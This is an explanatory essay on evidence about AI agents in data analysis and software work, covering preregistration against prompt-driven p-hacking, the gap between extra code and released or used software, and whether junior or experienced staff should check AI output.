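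Light checking does more harm when people choose among many results. For example, counting customers twice can make a chart show a startling jump in sales, and somebody choosing from 50 charts is likely to pass that one on.

### Keeping a search honest

The sales manager can avoid most of these problems by making a few notes before she opens the agent, starting with the decision she has to make. Observable, a company that makes data-analysis tools, suggests asking whether a different answer would lead to a different action. She might write that she will cut the northern region's discount unless it raised sales by at least 3%. If she can't write a sentence like that for the other 19 regions, she doesn't need their charts. Observable also recommends defining terms such as "revenue" and asking the agent whether a campaign had an effect, instead of asking it to show the campaign's effect.

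Researchers can learn little from analyses that aren't meant to inform a decision. *outrunning your headlights*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, describes how a researcher can run every analysis imaginable and gain little intuition about how to make progress.

Next she should decide which stores, months and measure of sales the main analysis will use, and what it will leave out. This gives her and the agent less room to drift towards a preferred answer. She can still explore afterwards, as long as she labels the results as exploratory.

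She should also have the agent save every prompt, query and result to a file, including those that produced nothing useful. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) says that rewording a prompt until the output fits a hypothesis is like p-hacking, and warns against leaving out the number and history of failed prompts.

Writing a plan helps less if she has already seen the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) stresses that a plan fixed in advance protects a study only because the data do not exist yet. Last year's sales are already in the warehouse, but she can let the agent explore half of the stores and keep the other half in a file it cannot open. A false positive from the first half has only a 5% chance of passing in the second, provided she tests it there once. Splitting the data makes real effects easier to miss, since a test with 80% power on all the stores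 has only about 50% on half of them. If the decision can wait, next quarter's sales would make a better test.

Finally, she should report how many comparisons she ran, so her colleagues know how sceptical to be. If her chart compares 20 regions, for example, she should write "the north had the largest rise of 20 regions" rather than "sales rose in the north".

### Running many analyses in the open

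Running many analyses can also make a result more credible, if the analyst reports all of them. An effect that holds under every reasonable choice of records, measures and adjustments is more convincing than one that appears in a single model. Analysts can show this with a specification curve, which plots the estimates from all the models in order of size. Building one by hand is laborious, but agents can do much of the work.

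Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to build one for the immigration question from 4,392 models that had passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, but the results ranged from strongly significant and negative to significant and positive. The choice of model created far more uncertainty than the sampling error within a typical model, which a reader of any single report would have missed.

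They also propose the m-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is. To calculate it, they find the share of acceptable analyses that give a result at least as high as the reported one and the share that give one at least as low, then double the smaller share. If 1% of analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. Among the statistically significant results that human teams had reported on immigration, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' own significant results, which is the pattern selective reporting would produce.

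Bertran and colleagues used AI agents to test one human team's red-card analysis. They gave the agents the team's documented method and let them make any choices it didn't specify. The new estimates clustered around the original, so the undocumented choices had made little difference.

An m-value depends on which analyses the agents happen to try. Replacing Claude Code with Codex changed few of the results, but different agents may miss the same things. All 4,392 models also use the same survey, so any flaw in it affects them all. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) argues that reviewers should judge each analytical choice across all the runs that use it, as well as each run as a whole. Otherwise a poor choice that many agents make can dominate the curve. A more basic problem, according to *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), is that it is often unclear what to conclude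 from such a collection, and summarising it easily loses nuance.

The sales manager could do this on a much smaller scale, by asking for ten reasonable versions of the one comparison that might change her decision on the northern discount and looking at all ten. If the rise in sales falls short of 3% in every version, she can cut the discount with more confidence. If the versions split evenly, her data can't settle the question, and running more versions won't help.

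## Following extra code through review, release and use

A chart has served its purpose once someone uses it to make a decision, but code must pass review and be released before anyone can use it. Researchers can measure how much of the extra code that AI produces gets through both steps.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools to estimate the effects of three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and submit a pull request.

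| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | about +30% |

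The last column adds up the three separate estimates, so it describes someone who has adopted every kind of tool. That person changes about 17 times as many lines of code as before but makes only 1.3 times as many releases. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they cannot publish releases themselves.

Each figure is an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts the same as one who goes from 50 to 100. Less active developers gained the most in percentage terms. In the most active quarter, interactive agents raised commits by 62% instead of 109%, so these developers' total output grew less than the table suggests.

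It is hard to work out what the adopters would have done without AI, because people often take up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a similar developer who had been active at the same point in the previous year. They used the previous year because many apparent non-adopters may now use AI in ways that leave no public trace. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had faded.

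Several checks support the result. Before adoption, the two groups' activity moved in parallel. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, they found no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by 23%, far less than the 109% for interactive agents. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. The estimate for autocomplete also roughly matches earlier field experiments.

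The figure for releases is the least certain. Most developers rarely publish a release, and the method excludes anyone who had not published one in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that reduces the sample from about 17,000 adopters to 2,800. Part of the gap between the increases in code and releases could therefore come from comparing different people, although the same pattern appeared among developers with both high and low activity. The 20% average increase in releases also varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's adopters, but hardly at all among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

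### More apps, but no more use

Released software still needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, excluding those from the largest technology companies. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by 2026. A long decline in new apps on Google's Play Store stopped and partly reversed. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

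They then added up how much people used each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's two stores. The total did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% on the App Store, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

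Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes apps easier to publish but developers still have to test them, polish them and adapt them to what people want. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited attention, since neither people's free time nor the first page of search results grows with the number of apps. The researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Records of what people do after installing an app would help. If people keep using it, too few people are probably finding it, and if they soon delete it, the app is probably not much good.

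They also argue that the extra apps have not simply matched people's tastes better, because a growing share reach almost nobody. That argument is weaker, since the number of apps that find users can rise even as their share falls. Suppose the number of new apps on the App Store doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Ratings also don't capture all of an app's value. An app that tracks one family's medicines may matter a great deal to five people and never get ten ratings.

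The flat total is harder to dismiss, but it covers little more than a year of agent use. People may take longer than three months to discover a good app, and developers may need several versions to make one.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues use a weak-link model to explain why the gains shrink. They divide software production into six layers, from lines of code to releases. At each layer, developers combine the output of the layer below with new effort, such as reviewing changes or fitting them into a project. If AI multiplies the code but the effort at the next layer stays the same, the increase in output depends on two numbers.

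The first is the weight, θ, which measures how strongly a layer's output responds to a small increase in what comes from below. The second is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more input from below can make up for missing effort. When σ is close to zero, the scarcer of the two sets the limit. For example, a reviewer with time for ten pull requests will get through ten whether 20 or 200 are waiting. If the input from below grows by a factor A, the layer's output grows by a factor of

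(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity and the weight from the effects of autocomplete, because it helps only with writing lines of code. The values that best reproduced those effects at the five later layers were 0.25 for the elasticity, which makes ρ equal to −3, and 0.75 for the weight.

This example uses equal weights (θ = 0.5) to keep the arithmetic simple, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimated θ to be 0.75. Doubling the code multiplies output by (0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3), which is 1.21, a rise of 21%. Eight times the code raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by no more than 26%, so the first doubling brings most of the possible gain.

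With the estimated weight of 0.75, a single layer lets more of the gain through. Doubling the code raises output by 43%, and unlimited code would raise it by 59%. But code has to pass five such layers before release, and applying the formula five times shows that unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. A 20% increase in pull requests would raise releases by about as much, because only two layers separate a pull request from a release. A company that can choose where to use AI may therefore get more from a modest improvement late in the process than from a huge one at the start.

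Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code. Files, commits and pull requests also rose by more than predicted. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help at later layers too, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. The gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take over more of those steps.

The model simplifies by using the same two numbers at every layer and holding people's effort fixed, whereas a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. It also assumes that the extra code would have been useful if people had had time to deal with it. If developers instead used agents to write small scripts for themselves, with no intention of releasing them, lines of code would rise sharply and releases would stay flat without any bottleneck. The elasticity of 0.25 summarises how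 the gains shrink, but it can't show whether a bottleneck is the reason.

### The same gap inside companies

Public projects don't include most of the software that companies write for themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking the work of engineering teams. Their data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list their work and mark it as finished.

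The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes in firms that had adopted it with changes over the same period in firms that had not yet adopted it or never did. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer in some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, although an ambitious engineering director might speed up approval and change other things at the same time.

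Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier assistants, which only suggested code or answered questions, had much smaller effects. All these figures are lower than those from GitHub, probably because they average over everyone in a firm, including people who hardly used the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the Jira tasks and epics (larger projects) that teams completed. Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Because the tasks might have become larger even if their number stayed the same, Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

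The 12% is an upper limit, so the true effect could be zero or, for example, 8%. An 8% rise in everything an engineering department finishes would be worth a lot of money. The result still shows that growth in finished work was well below growth in code.

Employment did not change measurably either. Chen and Stratton can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff, but for engineers alone a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible. If engineers write code faster, but firms don't finish much more work or employ fewer people, the time saved must be going into something else.

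After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Jellyfish had said of a preliminary version of the study, covering 500 companies, that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Both findings could be true if reviewers catch the extra faults before release, which takes more of their time but keeps the faults from reaching users.

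Jira can miss side quests because a task usually gets recorded there only when someone thinks it is worth writing down. An engineer who has an agent build a dashboard on a whim may never create a task for it. The dashboard then adds lines of code and perhaps a pull request, but it is not counted as finished work. Many side quests could therefore produce the same figures as a shortage of reviewers.

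### What happens after code is merged

Extra code can keep costing money after it passes review. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Google researchers Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.52 million code changes made at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. They focused mainly on C++, a programming language that companies use where speed matters. Over that year, AI's share of the company's new code rose from 29% to 69%.

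AI-generated changes caused more trouble than human-written ones before they were merged. They failed about 1.3 times as often when the company's systems tried to build a working program from them. Reviewers left 1.39 times as many comments and raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the change. The changes took 1.19 times as long to merge. These are raw comparisons, and the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33 for human-written ones. The difference in size probably explains some of the extra comments.

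Engineers undid merged AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones, at about 0.9 times the rate. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that tests and reviewers catch the serious errors in time. The rate could also be lower because some of the code, such as a dashboard nobody opens, matters too little for anyone to notice its faults.

The lasting drawback was greater use of computing resources. Over the year, processor time grew by 31% for functions (self-contained pieces of a program) written mostly by AI, compared with 25% for those written mostly by people. Memory use grew by 36%, compared with 25%. AI wrote about twice as many loops and made less use of the standard library, a shared collection of well-optimised code. A difference of 5% or 8% matters for a service with a billion users, but hardly for a script that runs once a week.

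Tran and colleagues also had an agent rewrite 50 functions. When the instructions named the specific inefficiencies to avoid, automated checks found 11% fewer of them than in rewrites with plain instructions. This suggests that better instructions can remove some of the inefficiency. The study mixed older and newer models, so its averages are a poor guide to the latest ones.

Upkeep depends partly on how soon someone has to rewrite the code. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 pull requests from people and five agents, made in the summer of 2025. From the merged ones, they took 1,560 commits for each agent and 1,560 for the human developers, and checked whether all the added lines were still there later. After three days, nearly half the human commits still had all their added lines, compared with a smaller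 share of the agents' commits. After three weeks, the gap remained but was small.

Other researchers have reached different answers. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) suspected that the disagreement came from the methods, so they analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked moved lines and whether large pull requests counted for more than small ones. In nearly every analysis, code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code.

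When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, code from Devin, an agent that developers leave to work alone, looked less durable in 15 of 22 versions of their analysis. But a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines in one project, so those lines are not independent evidence. When they allowed for this, only three versions still showed the difference, no more than they would expect by chance. None showed it when they compared code only within the same project.

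In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects for a year. Developers replaced agents' lines about as often as human ones, but when they replaced an agent's line, it was more often to fix a fault. Rahman and colleagues found that this difference in fault fixes depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each change. These studies give little reason to think that a typical line from a supervised agent needs more upkeep than a line from a person.

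A team with many more lines will still have more upkeep. In an earlier analysis of the same code, Rahman and colleagues weighted each pull request equally and found that 28% of agents' lines had changed by the end of 2025, compared with 34.5% of human lines. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a month, of which 345 later needed changing. If agents help it write 8,000 lines a month and 28% need changing, it will have 2,240 lines to change, more than six times as many. Agents can make some of these changes, but in this sample people made most.

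How long code lasts is a poor measure of its value. Developers keep changing a popular program because its users keep making requests, while an abandoned dashboard can stay the same for years. A manager who rewarded teams for durable code would reward some side quests that nobody uses.

### A shortage of reviewers or a surplus of unneeded code

There are two main explanations for why so much extra code leads to so little extra software. Useful changes may be waiting for review, testing or release, or much of the extra code may have had little value to begin with. The right response depends on which is true. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that companies could make teams smaller and move people to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. That would help a company with a backlog of good changes, but in a company full of side quests it would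 mean employing more people to release things that nobody needs.

The evidence for a shortage of reviewers is strongest inside companies. Two studies, one by Chen and Stratton and one by Tran and colleagues, found that AI-generated code takes up more of reviewers' time. Chen and Stratton connect this with the weak growth in finished work. Neither study shows that the code delayed in review was valuable.

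GitHub projects often have no review queue. In the sample collected by Popescu and colleagues, the median pull request from Codex was merged half a minute after opening. Three quarters of Codex's pull requests went to projects with no stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like, compared with 40.5% of those by people. Some developers had probably read the code in Codex before opening the pull request. Even so, these projects seem to have few users waiting for a release, which fits the second explanation better. The answers that Agarwal and colleagues received at JetBrains also fit it better, because many staff listed experiments that had not yet proved useful.

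Companies rarely measure the value of extra code directly. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study, describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month.

An interviewee at one organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that the tool was "clearly" doing something, but that they had no way to convert lines of code into money. That organisation cannot tell whether it needs more reviewers or fewer side quests.

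Better records could separate the two explanations:

| What to measure | If reviewers are the bottleneck | If the extra code has little value |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests without a planned task | Share stays about the same | Share rises |
| Time that changes spend waiting | Rises, and authors press for a review | May rise, but authors let many changes lapse |
| Effect of adding reviewers | More finished work and more use | More releases, but little more use |
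| Use of the extra changes after release | About the same as for other changes | Much lower |

Jellyfish already collects code changes and Jira tasks, so researchers could count the pull requests that have no linked task. A missing task would be only a rough sign of a side quest, because engineers also fix real faults without creating a task first. In a post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton describe training a model to sort engineers' tasks into categories. Researchers could use those categories to see whether AI shifts work towards experiments and internal tools.

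An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company could randomly choose 100 of 200 pull requests waiting for review and review them immediately. Three months later, it could compare how much people use those changes with how much they use the company's ordinary ones. Heavy use would mean the queue had been holding back valuable work. For changes without direct users, such as tidier internal code, the company could ask the engineers who maintain the code whether they would notice if the change disappeared.

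The two explanations can also both be true, because side quests take up reviewers' time. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a week, and her team used to submit ten useful ones. With agents, the team submits ten useful changes and ten side quests. If she reviews them in random order, only about five useful changes get through each week, half as many as before. Hiring a second reviewer would bring the number back to ten, but would add a salary. Reviewing the planned work first would have the same effect at almost no cost, as long as the team can tell which changes are side quests.

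## Giving the checking to beginners or to experienced workers

Whether a team saves money by giving the checking to a junior analyst depends on how many mistakes she lets through. Her time costs less than an experienced reviewer's and is often easier to spare, and she can ask AI to explain anything she doesn't understand.

AI can change a beginner's speed, the quality of her work, how much she learns, and how well she rejects bad output, and it can improve some of these while worsening others. She might finish a dashboard in half the time and with tidier charts, but learn nothing about the company's data and fail to notice that the dashboard counts some customers twice. A reviewer mainly needs to be good at rejecting bad output, and few studies measure that directly. Researchers also define "beginner" differently, as someone new to the job, new to one tool, less educated, or worse at the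 work.

### Where weaker workers gain most

The best-known result in beginners' favour comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer support staff, whose company introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model. Staff resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Novices and less skilled staff resolved 30–34% more, while the most experienced resolved hardly any more. The assistant had learned from successful staff's conversations, so novices who accepted its suggestions were often copying a good colleague.

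Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen model, suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which staff could send, edit or ignore. Of 5,940 support staff, 2,895 were randomly given access. Those with access identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These average effects are small partly because staff used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

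Staff with the lowest earlier ratings gained the most from the assistant. Among the top-rated fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these workers' routines. Staff typically handle two or three chats at once, and when the top fifth used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Everyone in the experiment had less than a year in the job, so it provides little evidence about experienced workers. Across all staff, the assistant made service faster and better liked, but the share of customers who came back did not change, so it did not solve more problems.

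Cruces and colleagues ran a trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Among participants without the assistant, those who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the rest (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The assistant raised scores at both education levels, but it helped the less educated more, which narrowed the gap by 75%, to 0.14.

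Education is not the same as job experience. The task was also self-contained and required no knowledge of a particular company. But a junior analyst who checks a sales dashboard has to know which discounts the accounts department records late, and that information may be missing from both the dashboard and the model.

### Where they gain little or lose

The evidence from software is less encouraging. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million code changes made by about 160,000 GitHub developers up to the end of 2024. In the United States, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. They then compared each developer's output at different times. When experienced developers went from using no AI to using it for 29%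 of their code, the American average, their commits rose by an estimated 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Experienced developers also accounted for almost all the growth in new combinations of software libraries.

The researchers could not detect a benefit to beginners from using AI, which is a slightly weaker claim than Daniotti's "Beginners hardly benefit at all" in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Their program sometimes misjudged who had written the code, which makes any effect look smaller than it is. They counted commits and did not measure quality, and their data end before agents became common.

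Other research on software suggests the opposite. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers, which Cruces and colleagues also summarise, found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and that the effects were larger among less experienced developers. On GitHub itself, Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains in commits among less active developers. The findings may differ because companies choose tasks for their junior developers and review the results, while many newcomers to GitHub work alone.

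In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) gave a random group of small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4. The experiment included 640 owners and lasted five months, according to an earlier version of the paper. On average, revenue and profits did not change measurably. But the adviser made performance nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have improved it by more than 15% for those who had been doing well. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

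Skill at using AI may matter separately from knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. Skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying AI's answers predicted who would gain more, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Beginners with little of this skill gained much less than beginners with a lot.

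The abstract of that paper mentions negative returns for the least skilled, but the results show smaller gains, not losses. It is also unclear what the skill measure captured, because it is described in one place as a self-assessment and in another as based on the students' behaviour. Twenty students dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, which makes the comparison of exam scores less reliable.

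More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated the user's expertise at the task from each transcript. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as a passing test. Novices succeeded by this measure in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices ended up with nothing and no code written, compared with 5–7% of other users.

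Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, but its method may exaggerate the difference in success between experts and novices. The model's rating of expertise took into account whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so someone could be rated a novice because the session went badly. Experts may also run more tests, which leaves more evidence of success. Each expert prompt led to about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for a novice prompt, so experts may leave more for their colleagues to check even if they succeed more often.

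### When the task is beyond the model

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed and presented new products, which GPT-4 could do well. In this group, consultants with access to the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it. Consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

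The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong:

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Rating for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 38 minutes | 84% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 31 minutes | 71% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 26 minutes | 60% | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI worked faster and wrote answers that read better, but more of their answers were wrong. A reviewer who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred those from the less reliable groups. The difference in correct answers between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the introduction to prompting clearly did not eliminate the extra errors.

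The consultants were trained and working in their own field, so professional skill alone did not protect them. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model might solve this problem easily. But it would still fail on some harder tasks, where a junior analyst is even less likely to know the right answer.

### What people learn while AI helps

A beginner who checks work badly today might still become a good reviewer if she learns on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for Anthropic with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The gap was widest on questions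 about finding faults in code, which is much of a reviewer's job.

People who used the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant could have written correct code for both tasks straight away, but many people used it for other things. Some asked up to 15 questions, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts, with up to six minutes on a single one.

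Of the trial's 52 participants, 29 had been programming for seven years or more and only four had less than four years' experience, although Anthropic describes the group as "mostly junior". The trial is therefore better evidence about people new to a tool than about people new to programming. At every level of experience, those who worked without the assistant scored higher on average.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked with it:

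| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
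| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The programmers without the assistant made more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them without AI. Shen and Tamkin think these programmers probably learned by making and fixing those errors.

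Cruces and colleagues found no such loss in Argentina. After the main task, participants answered questions about the business problem without using AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better. These questions covered a situation participants had just worked through, whereas the Trio quiz tested new technical concepts. Effort mattered in Argentina too, as people who relied heavily on the assistant did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

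### Does reliability explain the difference?

These results might be consistent if beginners gain where AI's output is reliable and lose where they have to judge it themselves. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, make this argument about students. They use "judgement burden" to mean the expertise and effort needed to tell usable AI output from unusable output. Weaker students find this harder because they know less about the subject, but they don't have to do it if a tutor checks the material first.

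The support staff and the Kenyan business owners fit this explanation well. The company had designed the support assistant for questions like those about late refunds, and its suggested replies were usually sound. A business owner who asked how to improve her shop received several plausible ideas and had to pick one. The consultants fit only partly, because their results show that AI can lower quality when it is unreliable, but not that weaker consultants lost more than stronger ones on the problem GPT-4 got wrong.

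Dang and Nguyen tested their idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, a lecturer used AI to generate podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions, and a named tutor checked and corrected everything before students saw it. The other half had no such material, and neither half had any the year before. The material was associated with a gain of 2.3 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of the gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The share of marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected without the material.

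That is what the explanation predicts, but any extra study material might have helped the same students. Isolating the effect of checking would have required another group given the same material unchecked. The comparison also uses only one earlier year, and students may have spent more of their revision time on the half with the new material.

Other results fit less well. In Texas, students who started with little knowledge of the subject had to judge ChatGPT's answers, yet they gained about as much from it as students who started with more. Alibaba's best staff did worse work apparently because the assistant disrupted them, not because they couldn't recognise a bad suggestion. The Trio assistant could write correct code, yet its users learned less.

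The pilot of the Trio trial helps explain when reliable output saves time. Among its 20 participants, those with the AI assistant were clearly faster because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax, which had little to do with understanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the instructions before the main trial, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

So the explanation is a reasonable guide to the quality of a beginner's work, but not to how much she learns. Researchers could test it directly by giving beginners and experienced workers the same AI output, varying the number of errors in it, and counting the errors each group catches and the good work it wrongly rejects.

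### Whether beginners are slower with AI

The evidence that AI slows beginners down is weak. All 26 people with the Trio assistant finished both tasks in time, while four of the 26 without it did not. The four Trio users who repeatedly had it find faults or check their code took 31 minutes, compared with an average of about 22 for the other users, but people who are struggling probably ask for more help. Daniotti and colleagues found no measurable gain for early-career developers, but that doesn't show a loss. METR's trial, the best-known one to find a slowdown, involved experienced developers.

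There is better evidence that beginners can end up with worse results or learn less. The Kenyan owners lost revenue or profit rather than time, and the consultants worked faster but made more mistakes.

These studies mostly time the person using AI, so they can miss a slowdown elsewhere in the team. The economist Deryugina describes a PhD student who had AI write a theoretical justification for a result on minimum wages. It produced plausible nonsense with many equations, which Deryugina says "took me forever to wade through". Suppose AI saves a junior analyst three hours, worth $50 each, but a data engineer whose time is worth $600 an hour then spends an extra hour finding out what went wrong. The company has lost $450 overall.

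### Deciding who checks what

The choice of checker depends on how much a missed error would cost. Suppose one in five AI-built dashboards contains a serious error. The junior analyst takes two hours to check a dashboard and catches half of these errors, while the data engineer takes half an hour and catches 90%. These figures are invented, but a team can replace them with its own.

| | Junior analyst | Data engineer |
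|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $100 (2 hours at $50) | $300 (half an hour at $600) |
| Chance that a serious error gets through | 10% | 2% |
| Total expected cost if an error does $1,000 of damage | $200 | $320 |
| Total expected cost if an error does $10,000 of damage | $1,100 | $500 |

The engineer costs $200 more than the analyst and reduces the chance of a missed error by eight percentage points, so she is the better choice when an error would do more than $2,500 of damage. If better models reduced serious errors from one dashboard in five to one in twenty, and the analyst and engineer each still caught the same share of them, the threshold would rise to $10,000. More of the checking could then go to the analyst. But catch rates may fall, because people grow less watchful as a tool becomes more reliable, and the remaining errors may be harder to see.

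Before anyone checks the dashboard, the person who would use it should confirm that she still needs it, because a junior analyst often can't tell.

The team can then separate checks with a known right answer from those that need judgement. Deryugina gives examples of both. One undergraduate handed in attractive graphs whose source links mostly didn't work, which any careful beginner could find by clicking on them. A PhD student described a statistical instrument as "strongly predictive" when its F-statistic, a measure of its strength, was about 4. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10, so a checker would have to know the rule to notice the mistake. On the sales dashboard, the analyst can compare the totals with the accounts and look for duplicate customers, but someone who knows the business should decide whether it makes sense to compare this December with last December.

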